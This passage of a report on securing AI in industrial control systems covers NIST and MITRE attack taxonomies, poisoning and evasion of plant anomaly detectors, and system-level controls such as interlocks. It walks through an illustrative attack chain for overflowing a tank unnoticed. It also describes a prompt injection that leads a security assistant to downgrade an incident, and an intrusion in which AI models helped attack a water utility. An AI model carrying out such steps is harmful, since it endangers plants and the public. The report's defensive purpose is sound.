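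Experiments also support the premise. They include CAISI's competition and another large public one, cited by Vassilev, in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. The practical advice is therefore sound for systems that accept free text, even if the theorem supports it less directly than NIST's announcement suggests. The same reasoning applies to the incident-response agents with verified guardrails that Sheh and Stanley describe in the April concept note. Verification can cover particular attacks or actions, but not every possible prompt.

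### Continuous updates and yearly shutdowns

Continuous updating suits a company that runs its own chatbot and can change a filter in an afternoon, but not a plant that has to wait for a planned outage. If a red team finds one new attack a month against an assistant that the plant can update only once a year, an average of six known attacks will be unfixed at any time, rising to twelve just before the outage. With weekly updates, there would usually be none.

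Faster updates also carry risks. Each update gives an attacker who has compromised the vendor another chance to deliver a corrupted model, and it can also introduce ordinary mistakes. Repeating the MEASURE 2.6 safety evaluation after each update limits how quickly an operator can update. But if a plant skips the evaluation to keep up with attackers, a bad update could do more damage than the attackers would.

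However, the plant can monitor a model without waiting for a shutdown. A computer outside the control network can receive copies of the model's inputs and outputs and check them for problems all year. Staff can update that computer as often as they like, because it can't send commands. The plant can also put the parts that need frequent updates, such as prompt filters, on the business network, and keep language models out of equipment that it can't easily change.

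Limiting damage suits plants best of Vassilev's three recommendations. Vassilev classes safety interlocks and approval workflows as guardrails and places them under Govern and Manage. An interlock, like the fixed limits on the pump's set-point, doesn't depend on the wording of a prompt and can stay the same for years. A plant that can't update often should therefore spend more on interlocks and on the ability to switch the model off, and rely less on filters.

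### Narrow and physically bounded inputs

Many industrial models don't accept language as input. A tank-level sensor that reports from 0 to 100 cm in steps of 0.1 cm has 1,001 possible readings. If a small model uses only this reading and the position of one valve, open or shut, an engineer can test all 2,002 combinations in seconds. No attacker could then find an input the engineer hadn't tested. Vassilev's theorems concern prompts to language models, so they give no reason to doubt this result.

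Few useful models are this small. A forecasting model that takes 10 readings an hour for 24 hours, each with 1,000 possible values, has 10⁷²⁰ possible inputs, so testing them all is as infeasible as testing every prompt to a language model.

But numbers have an advantage over language, because engineers can calculate limits without trying each input. In the demand forecast, software could keep estimate A within 50 MW of the protected estimate B by replacing any value outside that range with the nearest permitted one. With a weight of 0.9 on A, the forecast could then never be more than 45 MW from B, whatever the attacker sent. The limit would hold against new kinds of attack without being updated. Even without an attack, A would fall outside the range about one hour in nine if the errors follow a bell curve, and the forecast would lose some accuracy in those hours. Engineers can calculate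 similar limits for small neural networks, but for large ones the calculation becomes slow or the limits too loose to be useful.

The guarantee holds only while estimate B is protected and the weight is still 0.9, so someone can remove it by poisoning the model or replacing its file. The guarantee limits how far the forecast can move but doesn't show whether the data is true. False readings that agree with one another, like those in the grid example, stay within every physical bound, and red teams and updates can't solve this problem either.

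An operator can sometimes restrict a language model's inputs. The utility could replace the maintenance assistant's free-text box and library of outside documents with a form that lists pumps and permitted tasks. The form would stop most prompt injection, but it would also remove most of the reason for buying a language model. For jobs that can affect equipment, ordinary software behind the same form may work just as well, and engineers can test it completely.

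## From a deceived model to a physical effect

Limits on a model's inputs and outputs restrict how wrong it can be, but even a badly wrong output doesn't injure anyone by itself. If a detector accepts a false tank level, the only immediate effect is that no alarm sounds. NIST's taxonomy doesn't cover what happens next. Whether the tank then overflows depends on what the output controls, who or what acts on it, how fast the process moves and which independent protections remain.

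### Between the output and the accident

The harm caused by a detector's mistake depends on what the detector monitors. If the same software missed a fault, it could poison people at a chlorine dosing pump but cause only minor flooding at a car-park drain.

People may become less likely to question a model's advice over the years. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety information that the AI misses, and can lose the skills to run equipment by hand. Software that acts directly on the model's output lacks even this human check, which matters for false alarms as well as missed ones. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a survey of security for machinery on future mobile networks, notes that blocking legitimate control messages can do more harm than missing an attack. An attacker might therefore cause damage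 by provoking false alarms that trigger a plant's automatic response.

The speed of the physical process determines whether anyone has time to step in. A tank with a base of 2 m² and an inflow of 10 litres a second fills from 50 cm to a rim at 95 cm in 90 seconds. In a reservoir with a base of 2,000 m², the same rise takes 25 hours at that inflow, and someone on an ordinary inspection round would probably see it. According to the 6G survey, delayed messages can also push a control loop outside its safe range. Pasikhani and colleagues used delayed messages against a mixing process.

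Finally, there may be protections that don't use the model. A float switch that cuts power to the inlet pump at 90 cm works the same way whatever the detector's output, and so does an overflow pipe.

### ATLAS and ATT&CK for ICS

MITRE maintains two catalogues that together describe more of this path than NIST's taxonomy does. Both sort attackers' actions into tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's goal at some stage, such as getting into a network, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as using a stolen password.

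ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. Its July 2026 data file lists 16 tactics (MITRE, 2026). Most have counterparts in ordinary hacking, but AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging exist only in ATLAS. Staging includes training a substitute model, poisoning the target and preparing false inputs. EC-Council, a certification body for security staff, counted 170 techniques in August. This presumably includes sub-techniques, because MITRE counted 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques a year earlier.

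Much of the recent growth in MITRE ATLAS concerns language models and agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one joint project with industry, and a switch to monthly releases. Operators should record the release with each ATLAS identifier, as with NISTAML numbers.

ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The higher grades are "Demonstrated" and "Realized", and "Realized" means that attackers have used the technique in real incidents. The July release lists both model evasion and training data poisoning as "Realized", but a grade covers AI systems of every kind. MITRE's entry on evasion mentions malware detectors and biometric logins, so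 "Realized" doesn't mean that anyone has evaded a pump detector.

The other catalogue, ATT&CK for ICS, covers attacks on industrial control systems, whether or not they contain AI. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, has 12 tactics, 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Three of the tactics are closest to physical harm. MITRE defines Impair Process Control as manipulating, disabling or damaging physical control processes, and Inhibit Response Function as stopping safety systems, protective equipment or operators from responding to a hazard. Impact covers manipulating or destroying control systems, data and "their surrounding environment".

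Some techniques under Impact describe what the control room loses. MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020) describes a lasting loss of information, after which staff have to go to the equipment and restart it or run it by hand, though the process itself may continue undisturbed. MITRE's example is a series of attacks in Poland in 2025, in which the attackers wiped devices and damaged remote terminal units, protection relays and operators' workstations. Loss of Control is a lasting loss of the ability to issue commands. Denial of Control is a temporary loss of that ability, and MITRE warns that the process may keep running in an unwanted state. MITRE's *Damage to Property* covers broken equipment and harm to the surroundings.

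A deceived detector doesn't cause a loss of view in this sense, because the screen still shows numbers. ATT&CK has a separate technique, Manipulation of View, for screens that show false numbers. Operators go and check the tank when the screen is blank, but a steady reading of 50 cm gives them no reason to.

### No official bridge between the two

ATLAS links to ATT&CK, but not to the matrix for industrial plants. Of the 16 tactics in the July release, 14 refer to a tactic in ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix, which covers office networks and cloud services, and none refers to the ICS matrix. The Impact tactic in ATLAS links to the Enterprise version of Impact, which covers damage to business systems and data.

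MITRE's *External Harms* describes the ATLAS technique that comes closest to covering an accident. The technique covers harm outside the system under attack, to an organisation, its users or the public, so it could include anything from a chlorine leak to bad publicity. MITRE's catalogue of defences, D3FEND, lists techniques from both ATLAS and ATT&CK for ICS. The shared list is useful for searching, but it doesn't link specific attacks on a model to their effects in a plant.

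The catalogues also change at different times. In April 2026, MITRE split the Enterprise tactic Defense Evasion into two, but the July release of ATLAS still listed it as one. The AI-related techniques that MITRE added to ATT&CK in October went into the Enterprise matrix, while the new ICS techniques covered execution and command and control. Anyone who wants to trace an attack from a model to a physical device, such as a valve, therefore has to map the steps manually.

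### One attack as a chain

In this illustration, an intruder wants to overflow a tank without the plant's detector raising an alarm. The intruder has never seen the detector, so the attack is black-box evasion, number .025 in NIST's taxonomy.

| What the intruder does or causes | Catalogue entry | NIST number |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in with a technician's stolen password | ATLAS: Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) | None |
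| Copies normal readings from the historian | ATLAS: Collection (AML.TA0009) | None |
| Trains a substitute detector and prepares false readings on it | ATLAS: Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005), then Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) | .025 |
| Sends a command that opens the inlet valve | ATT&CK for ICS: Unauthorized Message, Command Message | None |
| Sends the false level readings to the control centre | ATT&CK for ICS: Unauthorized Message, Reporting Message | .025 |
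| The detector stays silent | ATLAS: Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | .025 |
| The tank overflows and ruins a pump motor | ATT&CK for ICS: Damage to Property (T0879) | None |

The NIST identifier covers only the middle of the attack, where the model is deceived. It leaves out the password, the valve and the motor, any of which might be the easiest place to stop the attack.

The 6G survey builds a similar table from three matrices, because one incident can begin in an office network, continue with an attack that blinds a detector and end in a physical process. Such tables are easy to get wrong. This one lists AML.T0043 as "Physical Adversarial Perturbation", but the name in MITRE's file is "Craft Adversarial Data". It also puts false sensor values under Modify Parameter, a technique for changing control settings, although the message techniques seem a better match. Those techniques have new names.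 According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message replaced Spoof Reporting Message, so a plant with older procedures may have the same attack on file under both names.

Investigators have a harder problem because they must work backwards from the damage. *Digital Twin-Assisted Mapping of ICS Telemetry to ATT&CK for ICS* (2026) explains that process data typically show an attack's effects rather than the attacker's action. Investigators can't distinguish a false signal from a stuck sensor or a leak using a flat level reading alone. They would need login records and network logs to fill in the missing steps, and if the plant keeps only process data, they may never know which chain of events occurred.

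### Four attacks and what they could lead to

The next table compares the main kinds of attack. D marks an entry that researchers have documented, with the setting, and I marks an inference. The levels are all inferences from where CISA and its partners say each kind of model usually runs and where its data comes from.

| Attack | Usual Purdue level | Entry point | Effect on operators | Possible physical result |
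|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 3, sometimes 0 (I) | Historian records, or a sensor that supplies retraining data (D, on recordings) | An alarm that should appear doesn't (D, on recordings) | A fault or overflow that goes on for longer (I) |
| Evasion | 0 to 2 (I) | Sensor readings, or the timing of messages (D, on testbeds) | The detector reports nothing unusual (D, on testbeds) | A slightly wrong mixture (D, on a testbed); an overflow or burst pipe (I) |
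| Extraction | 3 to 5, or a vendor's cloud (I) | Queries, or intercepted scores (D, on simulated or recorded data) | Nothing they would notice (I) | None directly, but a copy makes evasion easier (D, in simulation) |
| Prompt injection | 4 and 5 (I) | Manuals, tickets, emails or web pages (D, outside plants) | Wrong advice or a wrong work order (I) | A missed inspection and a failed bearing, or a dangerous set-point if the assistant can send one (I) |

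The evidence gets thinner towards the right. Researchers have deceived many detectors, but mostly on recordings, where no water could overflow and no operator was watching. No published case seems to connect a deceived plant model with physical damage outside a testbed. This may be partly because such a case would be hard to recognise, for the reason just given, and partly because attackers have simpler methods. The attackers in Poland damaged control equipment without, as far as MITRE's entry shows, deceiving a model.

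One recent incident involved both AI and a water utility but belongs in none of the four rows, because the attacker used AI as a tool and no model at the utility was deceived. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including a municipal water and drainage utility. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, an industrial security company that helped investigate, describes how the attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to carry out core parts of the intrusion and to look for a way into the utility's OT. The attempt to breach the OT failed. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* adds that the attacker's tools included a 17,000-line program for stealing passwords and moving through the network, and that the models produced no new industrial attacks but made known methods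 much faster. MITRE appropriately added the wider Mexican breach to ATT&CK in October.

### A calculation with invented figures

An example with invented figures shows why the last link in the chain matters. Suppose someone tries to manipulate a plant dangerously once a decade on average. The detector misses 20% of attempts, and operators always stop the ones it catches. When it misses one, a safety instrumented system should shut the process down, but that system fails 0.5% of the time.

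harmful events a year = attempts a year × share the detector misses × share of the time the safety system fails

| Situation | Calculation | Harmful events a year | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works as designed | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.005 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| The attacker has poisoned the detector, which now misses 60% | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.005 | 0.0003 | 3 times |
| The attacker can disable the safety system only | 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 | 0.02 | 200 times |
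| The attacker can do both | 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 | 0.06 | 600 times |

The first figure amounts to one harmful event in 10,000 years, and the last to one in about 17 years. Poisoning the detector multiplies the frequency by 3, and losing the safety system multiplies it by 200. Nobody knows the true number of attempts a year, but these factors don't depend on it.

The multiplication is valid only if the protections fail independently. Engineers usually derive a figure like 0.5% from random faults, such as a sticking valve, but an attacker's actions are not random. Suppose the attacker can also reach and disable the safety system in 1% of attempts. The safety system then fails in about 1.5% of attempts (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005), and harmful events rise to 0.0003 a year even with a sound detector. In this example, a 1% chance of disabling the safety system increases harmful events as much as poisoning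 that triples the detector's misses.

A plant can lose this independence without anyone noticing. If the safety system takes its level reading from the same sensor as the detector, one false reading of 50 cm stops both from responding. If a plant replaced a fixed safety limit with a second model trained on the same historian, one set of poisoned records could corrupt both models. Operators are another shared weakness. If they fail to act on 30% of the alarms, the figure in the first row more than doubles, to 0.00022, even though the detector and the safety system haven't changed.

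A utility with money for one improvement should therefore make sure that an attacker who controls the model, its data and its network still can't affect the safety system. A better detector is worth having, but under these figures even a perfect one could not prevent harm from an attempt that operators ignored.

### The criticism that taxonomies centre on models

In a penetration test, specialists attack an organisation's systems with its permission. They usually count the test as a success when they get in, for example by stealing data or taking over a server. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf argue in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (July 2026) that this measure misses some of the most important failures of systems that contain AI. In their main example, an attacker uses indirect prompt injection to make an assistant that sorts security alerts downgrade a serious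 incident, so no analyst sees it. The system has failed at its job, even though the attacker stole no password and broke into no server.

They also complain that research on adversarial machine learning is often "model-centric or pipeline-centric". Such research treats a model as vulnerable if a false input changes its answer or poisoned data changes what it learns. But the same wrong answer may not matter in one setting and may be critical in another. An attacker can also bring a system down through its workflow, tools or users, in a way that fits no category of attack on models. They say ATLAS catalogues techniques without defining what would count as a successful attack on the system's mission. The complaint also applies to NIST's taxonomy, though they don't single it out.

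In a hypothetical plant, an intruder who controls one unimportant drain valve opens and shuts it 200 times in an hour. The detector correctly reports each movement as unusual, and the operators, overwhelmed by alarms, miss the one about the chlorine pump. The model made no mistake and nobody tampered with its data, so the attack has no obvious NISTAML number. CISA and its partners warn of a related danger, that false alarms distract operators and lead to further human error.

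Allahbakhsh and colleagues define success differently. They consider a system penetrated if testers can feasibly make its AI behave in a way that violates an operational objective, such as "the tank never overflows", under stated assumptions about the attacker. A surprising output alone doesn't count. Like CAISI, they want testers to repeat each attack and to take even a moderate success rate seriously if the consequence is severe.

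Their case rests on reasoning and examples, and they ran no experiments to measure how many failures the usual approach misses. The 6G survey gives their case some independent support. It compares itself with 12 earlier surveys and finds that they evaluated detectors by accuracy and similar scores, and countermeasures by how well they blocked attacks. None evaluated physical consequences, such as a relay that cuts off power when it shouldn't.

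Defenders of the taxonomies can reply that a narrow one is meant to be used with others. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly leave attacks on the surrounding computers to traditional taxonomies. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends chaining ATLAS techniques together and using ATT&CK for the steps around them, such as abusing stolen credentials. The two AI taxonomies also complement each other. In June 2025, *Securing AI Systems* (2025) found no entry in ATLAS for property inference, which has its own number in NIST's taxonomy. Narrow categories also help with repairs. An engineer who knows that a detector failed through poisoning rather than evasion knows that it needs clean data and retraining. A taxonomy that included every physical consequence would need separate entries for boilers, locks and railway points.

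This is a good defence of the taxonomy as a set of names, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe the existing frameworks as complementary to their work. It is less convincing as a description of what happens in plants. Someone has to combine the three schemes, but MITRE provides no link from ATLAS to its ICS matrix, and a small utility is unlikely to have staff who know all three. The combined list would still not show that a tank fills in 90 seconds, which engineers have to learn from the plant itself.

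The proposed test of success can also be misleading. Suppose testers try 20 times to overflow a tank. They fool the detector 18 times, and each time the float switch stops the pump. Measured by the objective, the testers never succeeded, even though only the switch prevented 18 overflows. A manager who saw only that result might conclude that the system is secure. A useful report would give both the 18 and the zero, and name the protection that prevented the overflows.

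## Turning attack categories into controls for a plant

The float switch that prevented 18 overflows would have worked just as well against a poisoned detector or a stuck sensor, but few safeguards are that general. A utility worried about a contractor with access to its historian needs different measures from one whose maintenance assistant reads vendor bulletins. Both must turn the name of an attack into controls their staff can install and check, and no single document covers the whole process.

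| Step | Where to look | Result for the contractor's mislabelled historian |
|---|---|---|
| Name the attack | NIST AML taxonomy | Poisoning, .013 or .024 |
| Decide how much it matters | AI RMF | A limit on how many false tank levels the detector may miss |
| Choose a security outcome | Cyber AI Profile | Stored training data stays intact |
| Choose controls | SP 800-53, and later its AI overlays | Least privilege, audit logs, approval of changes |
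| Fit the controls to the plant | OT guide, ISA/IEC 62443, the joint guidance from CISA and its partners | A protected copy of the archive in its own part of the network |

The taxonomy also describes defences, but many of them alter the model or its training. NIST presents the November 2026 draft as a common language that can inform future practice guides, so it isn't meant to cover the later steps. The controls here are applied outside the model, so a utility can use them even on a detector it bought and can't change.

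### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0 lists outcomes that a security programme should achieve. It groups them into six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover), each divided into categories and subcategories. It is separate from the AI RMF, although both have a function called Govern.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the CSF to AI. The preliminary draft, IR 8596, has three focus areas: protecting the AI systems an organisation uses ("Secure"), using AI for cyber defence ("Defend"), and resisting attackers who use AI ("Thwart"). NIST's examples under Secure include power grids that use AI to balance loads, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*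 (2025).

A plant's anomaly detector can belong under both Secure and Defend, because intruders may attack it and it also helps catch them. The break-in at the Mexican water utility belongs under Thwart.

The draft sets the three focus areas side by side under the CSF's subcategories. One CSF subcategory, PR.DS-01, calls for protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of stored data. Applied to a plant's historian, it could lead to these questions, which are illustrations rather than NIST's wording:

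- Secure: who can change the records that train the detector?
- Defend: could an AI tool spot unusual edits to the archive?
- Thwart: would the archive survive an intruder who uses AI to find a forgotten account within minutes?

The subcategory specifies the result but not the method, so the utility could restrict accounts, keep a read-only copy or do both. The subcategory also covers only stored data, so it doesn't help against readings falsified at the sensor.

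NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft. It was still revising the contents when it issued its *Discussion Essay* (2026) for an April working session. It devoted a session in May to whether people could use the document, a fair question given that the draft's tables fill about 70 pages. The comments were supposed to shape a first full public draft, but that draft does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

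### Overlays that NIST has yet to finish

SP 800-53 contains far more safeguards than any one system needs. An overlay is a ready-made selection of these safeguards for a particular kind of system, with extra guidance on applying them. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced plans for overlays covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

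NIST originally aimed to publish the first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January it released a discussion draft, NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive models. This is the overlay that best fits a plant's detectors. One question NIST asked was how to identify the controls that an overlay can assume an organisation already has. This matters to plants because an overlay might assume that each user has a personal account, while some control rooms share one login so that operators can act quickly.

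The project has since changed its name from COSAiS to COSIS (Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems). NIST still says it "will develop" the overlays and that they will draw on the 2025 taxonomy. The overlays could eventually link the taxonomy's attack numbers to controls, but for now a plant has to make those links itself.

A plant can start with NIST's general control catalogue, SP 800-53. AC-6 covers least privilege, CM-3 change approval, CM-14 signed components, and SI-7 integrity checks on software and information. For language models, OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* maps 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's. Because it deals with generative AI, it could help a utility with a maintenance assistant but may not fit a pump detector, which is a predictive model.

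### The OT guide and ISA/IEC 62443

NIST began revising its OT guide, SP 800-82, in January 2026 and planned to add guidance on AI, machine learning and behavioural anomaly detection, Executive Gov reported. When NIST announced the September draft, it didn't mention AI among the changes. It listed network monitoring, the protection of system management functions and "zero trust", which means checking every request, even those from inside the network. The draft may still discuss AI in places, but NIST evidently didn't consider it one of the main changes.

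NIST has rearranged the guide around CSF 2.0, which should help anyone securing AI in a plant compare the guide's advice with the Cyber AI Profile function by function. Both documents are still drafts.

ISA/IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for securing industrial automation. Mimoso, in *Tatyana Bolton on IEC 62443 as a Global OT Security Standard*, identifies the International Society of Automation as its governing body. Under the series, a plant divides its equipment into zones, or groups with similar security needs, and lists the conduits, or communication paths, between them. Each zone gets a target security level from 1, for protection against accidental misuse, to 4, for protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources.

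Suppose the water utility puts its controllers, safety system, historian, model-training server and business computers in five zones. One conduit carries data from the historian to the training server, and another carries new model files from the training server to the detector. Engineers may overlook the second conduit because they use it only once a year, but an intruder could use it to replace the detector. Listing it prompts someone to decide who may send a file and what the receiving computer must check.

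Zones and conduits are much less useful against bad data from an approved source. A firewall can check which computer sent a reading and whether the message has the right format. A false level reading of 50 cm passes both checks, whether it is going to the detector or the training archive.

### Ten risks, only one of them cybersecurity

CISA and its partners list ten kinds of AI risk in OT. Cybersecurity is one, and the others are drift, poor explainability, alarm overload, dependence on AI, data quality, regulatory compliance, interoperability, complexity and reliability. The list is unranked, so a plant still has to decide which risks matter most for each model.

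This much attention to ordinary failures makes sense in a plant, because alarms that operators have learned to ignore help an attacker about as much as a poisoned detector does. Poor explainability makes both ordinary failures and attacks worse, because engineers take longer to find out why a model is wrong, which delays the plant's recovery.

The joint guidance groups its advice under four principles, the first of which is to understand AI. Staff should learn to check a model's output against other evidence, such as vibration or voltage readings or their own senses. A technician who hears a bearing grinding can act on that without knowing whether someone has tampered with the maintenance model.

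The second is to consider whether AI belongs in the OT system at all. CISA and its partners want operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. If the operator still buys AI, the contract should require the vendor to disclose any sign that the model can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The contract should also state when the operator can switch off AI features. These terms are hard to add after the purchase, and a plant with a fixed support contract may have little leverage.

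The third is governance and assurance. Testing should begin on equipment built for testing, move to realistic systems with real hardware, and only then reach the live plant. The operator should also set thresholds for reverting to a system without AI. CISA and its partners warn that international technical standards for AI mostly suit IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards plants need.

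The fourth is to build in oversight and ways to fail safely. Operators should list their AI components and everything that relies on them, log inputs and outputs, and keep a record of a known good state. The logs should identify the model separately so investigators can tell its actions from those of a person or an ordinary machine. Staff should add the model's possible failures to the plant's existing safety and incident procedures.

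### Drift or poisoning?

Suppose a detector that used to catch nearly every test fault starts missing some. The plant installed a new pump in March and retrained the detector in April, and a contractor left in May. Either the pump or the contractor could be the cause.

The likely causes are not equally common. An engineer can combine that knowledge with new evidence using Bayes' rule:

odds of poisoning after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if poisoned ÷ chance of it if drifted)

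Suppose drift is 100 times as common as poisoning, so the odds of poisoning start at 1 to 100. Missed faults are about equally likely in both cases, so they leave the odds unchanged. Then someone discovers that the training archive differs from a protected copy and that nobody approved a change. If this would happen in 90% of poisoning cases but only 2% of drift cases, through careless record-keeping, the odds rise by a factor of 45 to 45 to 100, a probability of 31%. These figures are invented, but they show how evidence from outside the model can make an unlikely suspicion worth investigating.

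| Evidence | More consistent with drift | More consistent with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training archive and protected copy | They match | Records or labels differ without an approved change |
| Model file and its recorded fingerprint | They match | The file has changed |
| Time when the errors began | After new equipment or a new production schedule | After an unexplained login or edit |
| Separate gauge | Agrees with the plant's sensor | Disagrees, though a broken sensor would too |
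| Same training repeated on the protected copy | The errors remain | The errors disappear |

If engineers suspect the archive, repeating the training is the most informative of these tests. Suppose the old detector caught 92 of 100 recorded test faults and the new one catches 61. That alone doesn't prove poisoning, because a model that has adapted to the new pump may handle recordings from the old pump badly. Engineers should retrain the detector from the protected copy, using the same settings and dates, and repeat this several times because training usually involves some randomness. If the results are all close to 90, something in the working archive caused the loss. If they stay near 60, drift is more likely.

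An attacker who poisons the training data through a sensor can defeat this test. In the attack studied by Kravchik and colleagues, the false readings arrive as ordinary data, so the protected copy would contain them too. Only an independent measurement from the same period, such as a technician's weekly reading of a gauge on the tank, would show that the readings were false. The plant needs to have taken such measurements before anyone suspected a problem.

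The usual fix for drift is to retrain the model on recent data. If an attacker has been poisoning that data, retraining completes the attack and may overwrite the evidence. Going back to the old model removes recent poison but doesn't correct the drift. It is safer to first stop automatic retraining, then save the model, data and logs, and run the plant without the model until someone has checked the saved files.

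NIST has recently begun to treat cyberattacks on AI systems together with harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report, IR 8621, that covers both. The report, which came out of a workshop with more than 400 participants, leaves monitoring and evidence collection to future work. For now, plants will probably have to write their own procedures for these.

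### Controls around the model

The table matches each class of attack to five system-level controls. It combines the joint guidance with the attacks described in earlier sections. Nobody appears to have tested the whole set of controls in a working plant.

| Attack | One-way data export | Signed models | Change control | Fallback without the model | Independent interlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
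| Poisoning | Keeps an intruder on the training server from reaching back into the plant | Reveals changes to the finished model, but not bad training data | A second person approves archive edits and retraining | Keeps the plant running while staff rebuild the model | Can stop an overflow that the detector misses |
| Evasion | Helps only if the attacker would come in through the export link | No help with false readings | Can stop an intruder from quietly raising an alarm threshold | Staff read gauges on site | Works if its sensor is separate |
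| Extraction | Blocks outside queries to a model in the plant, but exported data can still leak | No help | Someone reviews each new user or service that receives scores | Little help | Limits what an attacker can do with a copy |
| Prompt injection | Stops an assistant on the business network from sending set-points | No help with malicious text | Someone approves new tools and permissions | Planners work from equipment records | Can stop a dangerous set-point that gets through |

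A one-way export can use a data diode, a device whose hardware carries signals in only one direction. An intruder who takes over the outside computer has no electrical or optical path back. But that computer also can't request a lost message again, so gaps in the data are harder to repair. CISA and its partners also recommend audited staging buffers, which hold data for checks before it moves on. If the plant trains models outside, it needs a separate route, with its own protection, to bring the finished files in.

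To sign a model, the vendor calculates a fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. Before loading the model, the plant calculates the hash again and uses the vendor's public key to check the signature. Changing even one parameter makes the check fail. A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed with the vendor's key, but a vendor can unknowingly sign a poisoned model, and a thief with the secret key can sign any file. If a controller is too old to check signatures, an engineer can check the signature on another computer before installing the model.

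Change control usually covers software and control logic. For AI systems, it should also cover training data, labels and alarm thresholds, as well as an assistant's system prompt and permissions. Requiring two people to approve an edit would have made the contractor's relabelling harder. It also slows legitimate corrections, so a plant might require a second approval only for changes that could hide an alarm.

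The right fallback depends on the job the AI does. If a detector fails, the plant can usually return to fixed alarm limits, which are cruder but familiar. Running the pumps and valves by hand is much harder. Only 15% of respondents to a SANS Institute survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The figure comes from a report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group that campaigns for more OT security. It concerns manual operation in general, not the loss of a model, but it is a good reason to fall back on conventional automation before resorting to manual operation.

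The interlock is the only control in the table that can prevent physical harm after all four kinds of attack. As the earlier calculation with invented figures showed, its value depends on an attacker being unable to reach it. It also protects only against the conditions engineers designed it for, so a high-level switch stops an overflow but does nothing about a skipped bearing inspection.

These controls make little sense for a plant that has left its controllers open to the internet. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reported on recent attacks against hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the devices should not have been online, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with office systems. An attacker who can log in to a pump controller does not need to deceive a model, so a small utility should fix these problems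 before it spends money on signed models.

### Where IT habits clash with plants

Plants can't patch software as often as offices can, and drift means a model may need updating even when its software has no flaw. CISA and its partners recommend continuously refining models with new plant data and validating them in simulation before deployment. To reconcile the two, a plant can run the new model beside the old one for a month, without letting it raise alarms or send commands, and replace the old one at the next planned outage if the results are good.

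Active scanning can also cause trouble. A scanner sends messages to every device on a network to identify it and check for known weaknesses. Office computers normally handle these messages, but an old controller may freeze or malfunction when it receives one it doesn't expect. The 2015 edition of NIST's OT guide describes a scan during which a nine-foot robotic arm suddenly swung round. Monitoring a copy of the network traffic is safer, though it can miss devices that rarely communicate. Attack tests on a model require the same caution because thousands of test queries could delay a small detector inside a controller, so testers should use a copy of the model on separate hardware.

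Automatic blocking is the most dangerous of these habits. Office security software can cut a suspicious laptop off from the network, and the worst likely result is an annoyed employee. If it cuts off a pump controller, operators may be unable to monitor or control the pump. The detector from the first section raises about 525 false alarms a year. If each one isolated a controller for ten minutes, the plant would lose contact with it for about 87 hours a year without any attack.

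A plant can still automate some responses. Blocking a vendor's remote session is usually safe if nobody is relying on it, and so is stopping an AI assistant from filing more tickets. For anything that affects a running process, the software should alert an operator or move the equipment to a state that engineers have already verified as safe. Shutting the inlet valve might be safe for a storage tank, but on a cooling line it could destroy the machine being cooled.

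## Who must use these documents and who does

NIST's AI RMF and its adversarial machine learning taxonomy are both voluntary. If an automatic response shut off a cooling line and destroyed a machine, the plant would not have broken the law merely by ignoring them. Vassilev and colleagues state that the taxonomy does not create "any legal standard or any other legal requirement or defense under any law", so following it doesn't by itself protect anyone from a lawsuit. However, other people can give a voluntary document legal force.

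### How voluntary documents gain force

The simplest way to make a voluntary NIST document binding is to require it in a contract. The US Defense Department requires contractors who handle certain sensitive information to follow SP 800-171, a NIST guideline for protecting it. In May 2025, the defense contractors Raytheon and Nightwing agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle government claims that Raytheon had not met its cybersecurity obligations. A water utility could likewise require a detector's vendor to test for every kind of poisoning in the taxonomy. A vendor that skipped the tests would breach its contract, even though NIST calls the taxonomy voluntary.

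Large buyers can have the same effect on a whole market through their procurement rules. In September 2022, the White House budget office told federal agencies to use new software only if its producer attested to following NIST's guidance on secure development.

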